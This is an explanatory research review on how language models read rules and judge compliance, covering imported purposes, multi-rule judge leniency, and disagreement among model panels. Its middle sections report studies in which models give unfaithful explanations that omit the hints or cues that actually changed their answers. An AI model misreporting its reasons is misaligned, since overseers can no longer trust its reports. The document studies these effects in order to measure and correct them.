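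An imported purpose would be one cause of the epistemic gap. Arbel and Hoffman discuss a fertiliser company whose insurer refused to pay for a burglary because the burglars had left tyre tracks but no tool marks. A plausible purpose for requiring visible marks is to exclude thefts by the company's own staff. Suppose a model always assumes that purpose and accepts the tyre tracks as sufficient evidence of an outsider. It would give the same answer however often a judge asked and however she phrased the question. She would learn what the words mean to ordinary readers only if those readers assume the same purpose, and the model's consistency is no evidence that they do.

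Pruss and Allen object even to using a model that predicts public opinion perfectly. In their view, applying a legal term always involves a value judgment, and crowdsourcing that judgment gives it no democratic legitimacy. Waldon and colleagues advise judges to use models to find arguments that the lawyers may have missed, rather than asking the models directly for a word's ordinary meaning. They recommend trying several models and prompts and recording the settings. Instability matters much less for this use, because a judge who wants the best arguments on both sides doesn't need the model to favour the same side every time.

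### The same rule among other rules

The studies described so far mostly asked about one dispute or clause at a time, but developers usually give a model many rules at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues tested what difference this makes. They used 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and 500 scenarios, most of them drawn from collections of user conversations with AI systems. Six judge models, including two recent commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, decided whether the AI's response in each scenario broke the rules. The researchers ran every prompt five times and averaged the results, so that chance differences between runs were less likely to be mistaken for an effect of context.

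In one condition, the judge model received a single rule and assessed whether the response broke it. In the other, it received all 57, gave a verdict on each, and then gave an overall verdict. As noted earlier, 64.9% to 78.9% of rules, depending on the model, got significantly different verdicts inside the full set. Almost all of these changes were towards leniency. In one scenario, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 received only the rule against giving regulated advice, it judged that the response broke that rule. When it received the full set, it reported no "major violations" and cleared the response on every rule.

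Many of the largest changes were for style rules, such as those to be warm, creative or concise. But the models were also more lenient about 15 of the 20 rules that OpenAI ranks as most important, including one to try to prevent imminent real-world harm.

Liao and colleagues also counted how often a judge model's overall verdict on a set of rules conflicted with the verdicts it gave when prompted with each rule separately. A response broke the set if it broke any rule in it, so a model was inconsistent if, for example, it cleared a response on the full set after finding in a separate prompt that the response broke one of the rules. Models were inconsistent in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Their overall verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the verdicts on individual rules that they gave in the same reply, so the conflicts arose because the models judged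 individual rules differently when given the whole set, rather than because they combined those verdicts incorrectly.

Some of the rise in inconsistency with the number of rules is probably due to chance. Suppose a response breaks no rules, and a judge model wrongly reports a breach 2% of the time for each rule, at random and in both conditions. With two rules, the overall verdict and the combined separate verdicts would conflict in about 8% of scenarios. With 57 rules, at least one false report becomes likely in each condition, and the verdicts would conflict in about 43% of scenarios. The 2% rate is invented, but the example shows that inconsistency could grow steeply even if context had no effect. Chance can't explain why nearly all the changes in individual verdicts were towards leniency, which is stronger evidence that context matters.

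The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Prompting.** Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced inconsistency in three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it in Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer.
- **Training.** They used reinforcement learning to reward one open model, Gemma 4 31B, when its verdict on the full set matched its separate verdicts. Inconsistency on new scenarios fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts and only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules.
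- **Rewriting the rules.** In a system called RuleForge, one model revises the rules to make them less ambiguous while another searches for scenarios that are still unclear. The two best revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios consistent, and made 4% inconsistent. Both added a ranking of the rules and some exemptions.

The training made the model more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. Liao and colleagues chose the separate verdicts as the target, and they acknowledge that they could equally have trained the model in the other direction. Rewriting has a subtler problem, because a model that adds an exemption has to decide what the original rule was for and may write a purpose of its own into the text. But the developer can at least read the exemption and reject it, which is a good reason to prefer rewriting.

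### Error or reading in context?

Sometimes it is right to read a rule differently because of the rules around it. In law, the whole-text canon requires lawyers to interpret a text as a whole, and another principle favours readings under which its provisions don't conflict. The rules that Liao and colleagues used include "Be concise and conversational" and one about being thorough but efficient. A long answer to a difficult question might break the first rule when it is read alone but be acceptable to anyone who has read both, so a verdict based only on the first rule would be misleading.

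Liao and colleagues reply that legal texts usually spell out how their provisions interact, while a judge model decides how rules interact in its own reasoning, where the developer may never notice. That is a fair complaint about transparency, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are wrong. The melatonin case is harder to defend, because the model cited no other rule that would excuse the advice, and its remark about "major violations" suggests it had started looking only for serious breaches.

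A researcher could separate these explanations by testing the same rule alongside two different sets of rules. One set would contain rules that might reasonably qualify it, and the other would contain the same number of irrelevant rules of similar length, such as rules about font sizes or date formats. If only the relevant rules changed the verdict, the model would be reading the tested rule in context. If the irrelevant rules had the same effect, a long list would be making the model less attentive or less strict.

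Purpose importation is another possible explanation, since a model might infer from the whole document what its author cares about and read each rule accordingly. But reading for purpose should also make a judge model stricter in under-inclusive cases, such as the pig in the restaurant, so an almost uniform shift towards leniency looks more like a change in overall strictness. Liao and colleagues didn't separate out under-inclusive scenarios, though, and if there were very few, the results could hide stricter judgments in those cases.

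### When instability points to competing purposes

Variance across runs and wordings doesn't measure how much a model reads purposes into rules. A model that always treats the "no dogs" rule as a rule about noise would allow a quiet dog in every run and under every wording, so its variance would be zero. A model's verdicts on whether a wolf hybrid counts as a dog might split evenly even if the owner's purpose played no part in them. Making a judge model more consistent may therefore only make it read the same purpose into the rule more reliably.

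Instability can still be informative if two cases vary together. Consider again the quiet dog under the table and the dog barking on an open terrace. The words forbid both, but a noise purpose excuses only the quiet dog and an allergy purpose only the barking one. Each possible cause of instability would then leave a different trace:

| What changes from run to run | Quiet dog inside | Barking dog on the terrace |
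|---|---|---|
| Whether the model follows the words or a noise purpose | Varies | Always "broken" |
| Whether it follows the words or an allergy purpose | Always "broken" | Varies |
| Whether it assumes a noise or an allergy purpose | Varies | Varies in the opposite direction |
| How strict it is in general | Varies | Varies in the same direction |
| Nothing but chance | Varies | Varies independently |

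Suppose the model finds a breach in half of its runs for each dog. If it is alternating between the two purposes, it will find a breach for exactly one of the dogs in every run. If its strictness is changing, it will find a breach for both or neither. If its answers vary only by chance, each of the four possible combinations will appear in about a quarter of the runs. The rate for each dog is 50% under all three explanations, so testing the dogs separately and looking only at their rates would not distinguish between them.

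This comparison requires the model to judge both dogs in one conversation, and seeing them together may suggest a contrast it wouldn't otherwise have drawn. The researcher can avoid this by using separate conversations and comparing results across wordings instead of across runs. If the wordings that raise the rate for the quiet dog tend to lower it for the barking dog, they are probably changing which purpose the model assumes.

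Another check is to give the model each purpose in turn. If it had been alternating between purposes, it should reliably allow the quiet dog and prohibit the barking one when given the noise rationale, and do the reverse when given the allergy rationale. If its verdicts vary as much as before, competing purposes probably weren't the cause. Steadier verdicts are weaker evidence that they were, because a model that had assumed no purpose might also become steadier once given one. A model that weighs both purposes in every run, without choosing between them, could also produce verdicts that look like chance, so the absence of an alternating pattern wouldn't rule out competing purposes.

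## Comparing the reasons models give with what they do

Researchers can also ask a model why it reached its verdict to find out whether it assumed a purpose. A model that clears the customer with the quiet dog might explain that the rule exists to prevent noise and that this dog made none. This evidence is tempting because a single prompt can elicit an explicit purpose, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which purposes to test.

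It is also weak evidence because the explanation may not be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its verdict. Any of the rival causes described earlier, such as sympathy for a polite customer, could have led the model to clear him, and it might have mentioned noise only because it was a plausible justification. Or the model might have relied on the purpose of preventing noise but cited the dog's small size instead. The second possibility may explain why the reasoning that Nunes and colleagues sampled seldom mentioned purpose.

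Experiments on other tasks have often found unfaithful explanations. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these influenced models' answers without appearing in their step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

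Young then tested 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the problem is common but varies widely between models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A researcher who reads only the final answers could miss most of these acknowledgements, although short answers also have less room to mention every influence.

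In these experiments, the researchers put the hint in the prompt, so they could compare the model's answers with and without it. Researchers can't remove an imported purpose this way because it isn't in the prompt. The nearest substitute is to tell the model that the rule doesn't have that purpose.

### Four combinations of reason and verdict

For the quiet dog, a model either names the noise purpose or doesn't, and its verdict either changes or stays the same once the researcher rules that purpose out:

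| | Verdict changes | Verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Model names noise** | It probably used the purpose and reported it | It cited the purpose but may not have needed it |
| **Model doesn't name noise** | It probably used the purpose without reporting it | Nothing suggests that the purpose mattered |

Someone who read only a model's explanations would miss any purpose the model used but didn't mention, and might attribute the verdict to a purpose that didn't affect it. But a model that cites noise, then keeps its verdict when the dog is no longer quiet, hasn't necessarily given a false reason. It may have had two sufficient reasons for allowing the dog, for example that it was quiet and that it was too small to frighten anyone, so removing one wouldn't change the verdict.

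Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that some tests include only cases where the inserted factor changed the answer, so a model could get a perfect score by mentioning everything. They prefer to measure the correlation between whether a factor changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it, which uses all four combinations of the two.

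In an invented example, a researcher tests a model on 100 rules and excludes one likely purpose for each. The model names the purpose and changes its verdict on 30 rules, names it and keeps its verdict on 20, changes its verdict without naming it on 10, and does neither on 40. It therefore named the purpose in 30 of the 40 cases where the purpose affected its verdict, or 75%. The correlation between naming the purpose and changing the verdict is (30 × 40 − 20 × 10) ÷ √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60), or about 0.41. If the model had named the purpose for all 100 rules, the 75% would rise to 100%, but no one could use its explanations to tell which verdicts depended on a purpose.

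Cheah and colleagues also used this idea in training. They inserted random words or a user's opinion into prompts, and rewarded two small models for mentioning an insertion only if it had changed their decision. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. Models trained instead to predict which insertions would change their decisions became good at predicting, but still didn't mention those insertions in their explanations. Training on one kind of insertion transferred poorly to the other, so there is little reason to expect it to make a model disclose purposes it has read into a rule.

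### Denying the purpose that the model named

The test for a rule starts from the model's own explanation, whereas a rationale edit starts from purposes that the researcher chose:

1. Give the model the rule and the case with no stated rationale, and ask for a verdict and a reason. Repeat this many times.
2. Record which purpose, if any, each explanation names. Suppose that it is usually preventing noise.
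3. Add a sentence to the prompt that denies this purpose, such as "The rule has nothing to do with noise."
4. Ask again in a new conversation, so that the model can't see its first answer and defend it.
5. Compare the rate of "rule broken" verdicts before and after the denial.

If the model was excusing the quiet dog because it took the rule to be about noise, denying that purpose should raise the rate at which it finds a violation, say from 0.40 to 0.85. Two controls help show how much the rate would have risen anyway. The first denies a purpose that the model never named ("The rule has nothing to do with parking"), to test whether any such remark makes the rule sound stricter. The second mentions noise without denying anything ("The owner measured the noise level in March"), to test whether drawing attention to the subject is enough.

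Researchers can also make the purpose irrelevant to the case, though this doesn't work for every case. Suppose a model decides that a squealing pig breaks the "no dogs" rule. If the researcher adds a band so loud that nobody can hear the pig, a model relying on the noise purpose should now let the pig stay. The band doesn't help test the quiet dog, because a model relying on that purpose would let the dog stay with or without music. For the dog, a separate sign with a rule that noisy guests must leave would work better, since it suggests that the dog ban has a different purpose, but adding a second rule can change verdicts for other reasons.

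If the verdict stays the same after the researcher denies the noise purpose, the result is hard to interpret. The verdict may never have depended on that purpose, or the model may have replaced it with another that also excuses the dog, such as sparing guests who are afraid of large animals. It would help to read the new explanations and deny any replacement purpose too. Asking for reasons can also lead the model to invent purposes it would not otherwise have considered, so the researcher should run some prompts that ask only for a verdict and check that each verdict is equally common with and without the request for reasons.

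The closest published experiment concerns choices between candidates, not rules. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested small open models on questions such as which of two films had the director who died later, and showed them short profiles of several films. When Llama 3.1 8B rejected one film because its profile didn't mention the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence stating a death and asked again. The model switched to that film. It did not switch when Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, or added either sentence to the profile of a film the model hadn't mentioned.

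Few cases were that clear. In the main comparison, with three models and about 380 usable items, supplying the missing fact changed the model's choice in 25 items where the irrelevant sentence failed to, and the reverse happened in 7. The difference is statistically reliable, but the net change is only about 5% of items. Three other models showed no clear effect. Rastogi's strongest result depended on where a sentence was placed, not on the content of the reason. When the models had six options, an irrelevant sentence attracted them in 36 items only if he put it in the rejected film's profile, and in 9 only if he put it in the unmentioned film's profile. Similarly, any sentence about noise could disturb a verdict that already depended on noise, which is why the control about measuring noise levels matters.

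Before any editing, Rastogi also found reasons to doubt the models' explanations. About 32% of the specific complaints were about a fact that the profile actually contained. In a pilot, models named a missing fact in 20.8% of items without being asked and in 72.5% when asked to, but their accuracy hardly changed. Many of the extra reasons may therefore not have affected their choices.

A researcher could also ask the model to write the edit. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models are consistently better at rewriting an input so that their own prediction changes. In the restaurant example, the model would propose an addition to the sign to reverse its verdict, and the researcher would test it. A reversal would show that the model can predict its own behaviour, but the addition might have little to do with why the model originally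 cleared the dog.

### Errors in labelling the reasons

Researchers have to label each explanation with the purpose it names. With thousands of explanations, they will usually use another model or a keyword search, and the choice of method can change the result.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. A keyword search found that models acknowledged the hint in 74.4% of cases. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three models also reviewed the cases that the search had missed. It was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one of these two methods and seventh by the other.

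These disagreements were mostly about what counts as an acknowledgement. In 883 of the opinion cases, the panel method found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened only twice. The models had usually mentioned the opinion, but Sonnet classified them as not having relied on it. The same difficulty would arise with a verdict that names a purpose and then disregards it, such as "The ban is probably about noise, but a dog is a dog, so he broke it."

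Another problem, which doesn't arise with hints, is that a labelling model may read a purpose into an explanation that doesn't state one. For example, if a model writes only that "the dog was quiet", it has mentioned a fact that would matter under a noise rule, but it hasn't named a purpose. The labelling model may still record "preventing noise", and the researcher would then attribute that purpose to the model under test. One precaution is to require the labelling model to quote the words that state the purpose, and to put explanations that only imply one in a separate category. People should also check a sample of the labels without seeing the verdicts.

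Even moderate errors can distort the results. Suppose ruling out a purpose changes a model's verdict on 100 rules, and the model had named that purpose for 90 of them. If the labelling model misses a fifth of those mentions, it will record 28 unreported purposes instead of the actual 10. Misreading the verdicts can also distort the results. In 17.1% of the responses Rastogi could check, one of his programs initially recorded the option the model had just rejected as the model's choice. Without the correction, he would have reported six statistically significant comparisons instead of four.

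### Reasons and decisions in frontier models

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) compared explanations with behaviour in more capable models, though it studied decisions rather than how models read rules. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a professional about to deploy an AI system, for instance in a hospital. They could inspect safety evidence first, sometimes at a cost, or deploy at once. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a cancelled deployment scored zero. Each model gave its decision and a few sentences of explanation.

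Tafveez then took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, changed one feature and asked again. Three of these changes correspond to different combinations of reason and behaviour:

| Change to the scenario | Decisions that changed | Explanations that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection becomes free | 91–100% across models | 97–100% across models |
| Problem becomes more likely (Sonnet 4.6) | 30% | 92–97% |
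| Evidence takes the form of a report | 48–80% across models | 20–68% across models |

When inspection became free, the models nearly always changed their decision and mentioned the cost. When Tafveez raised the stated probability of a problem to 70%, Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned it but changed its decision in only 30% of 37 cases. The models changed about half to four-fifths of their decisions when the prompt described the available evidence as a report that might be in the records rather than as general background material, and they often didn't mention the report in their explanations.

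The result for Sonnet 4.6 is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, because a careful person can mention a risk, give it some weight and still decide that inspecting isn't worthwhile. In the main experiment, raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased Sonnet's inspection rate from 60% to 81%, so the probability did have some influence. Opus 4.8 changed its decision in 66% of the edited cases. Tafveez picked cases where each change might matter, so the percentages don't show how often it matters in general.

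The result for reports is more worrying for anyone who relies on explanations, but it also has limits. It comes from 25 cases per model, and Tafveez notes that a number is easier to mention than a difference in phrasing. Two people checked the labels for the type of reasoning in the explanations, but not the labels for whether a model mentioned the change. An unstated purpose is more like the phrasing than the number, because the prompt contains no figure or phrase for the model to repeat. If the analogy holds, models will often leave an imported purpose out of their explanations, but only an experiment on rules could establish that.

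### Intentions that models infer

Research on conversation asks a related question, which is whether models infer the right intention when a speaker leaves it unstated. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, wrote everyday questions, put each into several short scenes and asked what the speaker was implying. The models chose from five interpretations. On 400 difficult items, the best of 12 models, o3, agreed with the human consensus 67% of the time, while individual people averaged 88%. (The paper's introduction gives different figures for its difficult items, with GPT-4o best at 76% and people at 89%.)

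Many of the errors came from models reading too much into a scene. In one, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had earlier ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to be turned down. People took the request literally, but a model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

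Arai and Ren describe such over-reading as systematic but don't report how often it occurred. They also chose some of the difficult items because models and people had disagreed on them, which exaggerates the gap between the two. Prompting models to be cautious or charitable, or guiding their reasoning, helped small models considerably but made little difference to large ones. On earlier benchmarks, models mostly made the opposite mistake and took indirect remarks too literally, so these results don't show that models generally assume too much about a rule's author.

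A similar benchmark for rules could show people and models a bare sign and ask what it is for, with "can't tell" among the answers. Models that chose a specific purpose much more often than people did would be over-reading the sign. This result wouldn't establish that the purpose affected their verdicts, because a model can infer an intention correctly without acting on it.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found this gap inside six small open models. Each message presented something the sender had made, such as a birdhouse, and an earlier sentence showed whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism. Both versions ended with the same words. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal activity, and tested it on phrasings it hadn't seen. The probe identified what the sender wanted essentially every time, while a classifier that used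 only the words of the message did no better than chance.

Yet three of the six models respected the wish for recognition in only 57–65% of their replies and offered unrequested feedback in the rest. The other three respected it in 82–93% of theirs. Kwon then altered the internal activity of Qwen2.5-3B, one of the first three, along the direction that separated the two intentions, and the model's rate of respecting the wish rose from 65% to 98%.

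The messages in that test stated the sender's wish fairly openly. In another test, the sender mentioned only that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. The probe still identified the likely wish 87–95% of the time, but in this test the words alone were enough to identify it 65% of the time, and the models' failure to act on the wish was weaker. Rules with no stated purpose are more like this harder test.

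### What a probe could add for rules

A researcher could train a probe on many rules with stated rationales, some about noise and some about health, and then apply it to the bare "no dogs" sign. If the model's internal activity resembled its activity under a noise rationale, that would be some evidence that it had inferred a noise purpose, even if the model never mentioned noise in its explanation. The probe would have to work on rules and wordings outside its training set. Otherwise, the probe might only have picked up that the word "dog" often appears near "barking".

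Such a probe couldn't prove that the purpose affected the verdict. Most readers know that dog bans are often about noise, but a strict textualist who knows this will still rule against the quiet dog. Kwon's results show that a probe can detect information where it has little effect on the replies. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe worked perfectly at the 24th layer, but altering the activity there barely changed the replies. The same kind of alteration four layers later did change them.

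Altering the activity is therefore a better test than reading it, but it needs controls as well. When Kwon tried to make models offer support instead of solutions, random changes of the same size had about as much effect as the learned one. In two models, the change that protected senders from unwanted feedback also removed most of the feedback that other senders had explicitly requested. In the restaurant example, a change meant to strengthen the noise purpose might just make the model more lenient. Testing both the quiet dog and the squealing pig would reveal this, because only general leniency would make the model more likely to admit both.

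A probe trained on two purposes also has to label the sign with one of them, even if the model assumed a third purpose or none. A method that describes the model's internal activity in ordinary words would avoid this. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) presents one that describes what a coding model is about to do next. The researchers checked it by transplanting the same activity into the model while it processed a program in another language, which usually triggered the same operation. But this tested descriptions of the model's own next step rather than the purpose of someone else's rule. When they used the method on sets of examples that followed an unstated pattern, such as words paired with their opposites, it described the pattern correctly only 36.2% of the time on average.

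All of these methods need access to a model's internal activity. Outside researchers have that access for open models but generally not for commercial ones. To study commercial models, they would have to rely on the developer or go back to comparing verdicts.

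## Disagreement among models reading the same rule

A researcher can also give several models the same rule and case and see whether they agree. If models that read English competently disagree about whether "no dogs" covers a case, something beyond the words must explain the difference, and an assumed purpose is one candidate. This approach takes little effort and, unlike a rationale edit, doesn't require guessing in advance which purposes the models might assume.

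Models that agree about a rule may all have followed its words or all assumed the same purpose. Disagreement can also come from differences in how the models understand a vague word, how strict they are, or how well they followed the story. It is therefore more useful for finding rules that deserve a closer test than for showing how any one model read them.

### Measuring a split

The usual measure is entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and rises as they divide more evenly. If p is the share of judges who give each verdict, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. For five judge models there are only three possible values:

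- 5 to 0 gives 0 bits.
- 4 to 1 gives −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.72 bits.
- 3 to 2 gives −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits.

A rule's score is an average over many scenarios. A score of about 0.49 could mean that the models split 3–2 in half the scenarios and agreed in the rest, or that a single model dissented in two-thirds of the scenarios and all agreed in the rest, so it helps to report the share of scenarios without consensus as well. You can't tell from either figure which model dissented. If it was the same one every time, that model may just be stricter than the others.

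### Five models and 56 rules

He and colleagues applied this measure to five open models: Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B. They adapted 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic published for Claude. The original principles were written for choosing between two responses, for instance by picking the one that "most supports and encourages freedom". The adapted rules apply to a single response, which "must support and encourage" freedom. The scenarios came from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Each judge model was given a user's prompt, the response and one rule, and classified the response as compliant or not.

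In a sample of 1,000 scenarios, the panel had no consensus more than half the time on 20 of the 56 rules. The models disagreed most often on a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", with at least one model dissenting in 94% of scenarios. A rule that it must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" came next, at 86%. Even on one of the least disputed rules, about respecting freedom of thought and religion, the panel was divided in 21% of scenarios.

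On the equality rule, the panel's judgments had an average entropy of 0.81. Five models that tossed coins would average 0.83 and disagree in 94% of scenarios. But the models probably weren't guessing. He and colleagues also had one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, judge all 56 rules under 12 different instructions on how to interpret them, and its judgments varied least on the equality rule. Hardly any instruction changed that model's reading, at least, so the panel's split looks more like a disagreement between fixed readings.

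A likely cause is that the rule has nothing to do with most of the scenarios. Suppose a user asks for a lentil soup recipe and gets one. A literal reader would say that the recipe does not "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". A reader who supposes that the rule exists to prevent discrimination would say that the recipe complies because it discriminates against nobody, which would be purpose importation. But a reader with no view of what the rule's author wanted might also pass the recipe, because a rule about equality doesn't seem to apply to soup.

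He et al. criticise Constitutional AI for not checking whether a rule applies to a situation, yet their own prompt asks for a yes or a no. They also reworded Anthropic's comparative rules as absolute demands, which may have made the problem worse. Asking which of two recipes better supports equality is odd but harmless, whereas asking whether a single recipe supports equality forces the model to judge it by a rule that doesn't apply. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the adapted rules and not from Anthropic's originals.

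### How the default leaning is computed

The default-leaning test described earlier uses only scenarios where the textualist "Narrow" and purposivist "Broad" instructions produce opposite verdicts. Each scenario scores +1 if the model's uninstructed verdict matches Broad and −1 if it matches Narrow, and the leaning is the average score.

Suppose Broad and Narrow conflict in 80 of 1,000 scenarios, and the uninstructed verdict matches Broad in 60 and Narrow in 20. The leaning is (60 − 20) ÷ 80 = 0.5. This calculation excludes the other 920 scenarios, so even a strong leaning may affect few verdicts.

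When He and colleagues compared the uninstructed verdicts with all 12 instructions, the closest matches were often instructions that favour a wide scope, such as "General Terms" (apply general language broadly). The worst matches were often restrictive ones, such as "Omitted Case" (don't stretch a rule to situations it doesn't address). The models leaned towards broad readings overall, but this varied by rule. The rules about existential risks and about supporting life, liberty and personal security drew broad readings, while the rules about offending non-western traditions and about being ethical and avoiding toxicity drew mostly narrow ones.

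A tendency to answer "complies" may explain the results on these four rules more simply than purposivism does. The two rules with a broad leaning require something positive. A narrow reader would say the soup recipe breaks the rule because it does nothing about existential risk, while a broad reader would say it complies. The two rules with a narrow leaning mostly forbid things, so a narrow reader would say nearly everything complies, while a broad reader might look for subtler violations. A model that tended to answer "complies" would therefore show the observed broad leaning on the first pair and narrow leaning on the second.

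Four rules can't establish this, especially since the researchers picked them as extreme examples. They could easily check it with their existing verdicts by calculating the leaning separately for scenarios where Broad is the stricter reading and scenarios where it is the more lenient one. A model that really reads for purpose should match Broad in both.

### Breadth is not the same as purpose

The label "Broad" is also ambiguous. It suggests a rule that covers more, but the Broad instruction tells a model to serve the rule's purpose, which can narrow a rule as easily as widen it. So a "broad leaning" could mean that a model reads words widely, serves the rule's purpose, or does some of both.

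Two cases are enough to separate these possibilities for the restaurant, a quiet dog and a squealing pig:

| How the model reads "no dogs" by default | Quiet dog | Squealing pig |
|---|---|---|
| By its plain words | Broken | Not broken |
| With a wide scope ("dogs" means animals) | Broken | Broken |
| By a noise purpose | Not broken | Broken |
| Leniently, whatever the case | Not broken | Not broken |

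A test that uses only the pig can't distinguish a model that gives the rule a wide scope from one that reads a noise purpose into it. If the test uses only the dog, a model that reads in the noise purpose looks lenient. An experiment could therefore give each model four instructions instead of two. General Terms and Omitted Case would vary only the scope, and two stated rationales would vary only the purpose. The researcher would then report each model's leaning on scope and its leaning on purpose separately.

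Two models could both follow the Broad instruction and still disagree, because one reads the rule as meant to limit noise and the other as meant to protect people with allergies. Stating the purpose would fix this weakness too.

### What instructions did to the disagreement

For the five rules with the highest entropy, He and colleagues gave the whole panel each of the 12 instructions in turn, on 5,000 scenarios. The table shows the average entropy with no instruction, with Narrow, with Broad, and with whichever instruction reduced it most.

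| A response must... | None | Narrow | Broad | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

He and colleagues conclude that specifying an interpretive strategy makes judges more consistent, though the best strategy depends on the rule. The improvement is real, but two features of the design probably exaggerate it. They chose these rules because the models disagreed so much about them without an instruction, so almost any other prompt had a good chance of producing more agreement. Also, as in the default-leaning test, only the prompts with an instruction contained the remark about ambiguity.

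The Narrow column, where all the models were told to infer no purpose, matters most for purpose importation. If the models disagreed mainly because they assumed different purposes, this instruction should have removed most of the disagreement. It removed about a fifth for three of the rules and almost none for the other two. Either the models didn't follow the instruction or they were mostly disagreeing about something else, such as what counts as caution or whether a soup recipe has to mention equality. The panel's entropy is therefore not a good measure of how much purpose these models import.

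### What rewriting the rules did

In a second experiment, He and colleagues left the judge alone and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite five rules to make them less ambiguous. One method showed it scenarios that had caused disagreement and asked for revisions. The other used reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreement and a smaller one for staying close to the original wording. The best revisions cut entropy on new scenarios dramatically. A rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery became one that it must "not promote or condone" them, and its entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. (One passage in the article swaps the original and the revision.)

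Three of the five best revisions replaced a positive duty with a ban, and the soup recipe obviously passes under a ban. This fits the idea that much of the original disagreement was about responses that had nothing to do with the rule. It can't fully explain the drop in entropy, because the other two revisions kept a positive duty and their entropy also fell to nearly zero.

These entropies come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, reading each rule under the 12 instructions. They don't show that different models would agree about the new wording, because a rule can be read differently by different models even when one model's reading changes little between instructions. The equality rule had the highest entropy across the panel and the lowest across instructions. The torture rule was nearly the reverse, with little disagreement among the models but readings that varied greatly from one instruction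 to another.

Low entropy also does not measure whether a revision preserved the rule. The prompting method turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a demand for at least one original "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. Seven people rated the revisions from −1 (meaning changed significantly) to 1 (mostly preserved), and this one averaged −0.86. The revisions from reinforcement learning scored much higher, but He and colleagues still want a person to review the result.

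### Three judges and one specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for disagreement on a larger scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had three models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, so doing what the user asks conflicts with giving good business advice. The models also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests.

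Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each request. For each one, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and the researchers used that scale to score all twelve responses automatically. They calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each of the two values and took the larger as the measure of disagreement. The models diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases.

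That result is weak evidence of how models read rules, because the twelve models were not given a rule and their developers may have trained them towards different values. In a later, more relevant step, Zhang and colleagues gave three judge models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's entire Model Spec and asked whether responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Across 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the responses, with an average of 72%.

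Raw agreement like this looks better than it is, because judges who answered at random would often agree too. Kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

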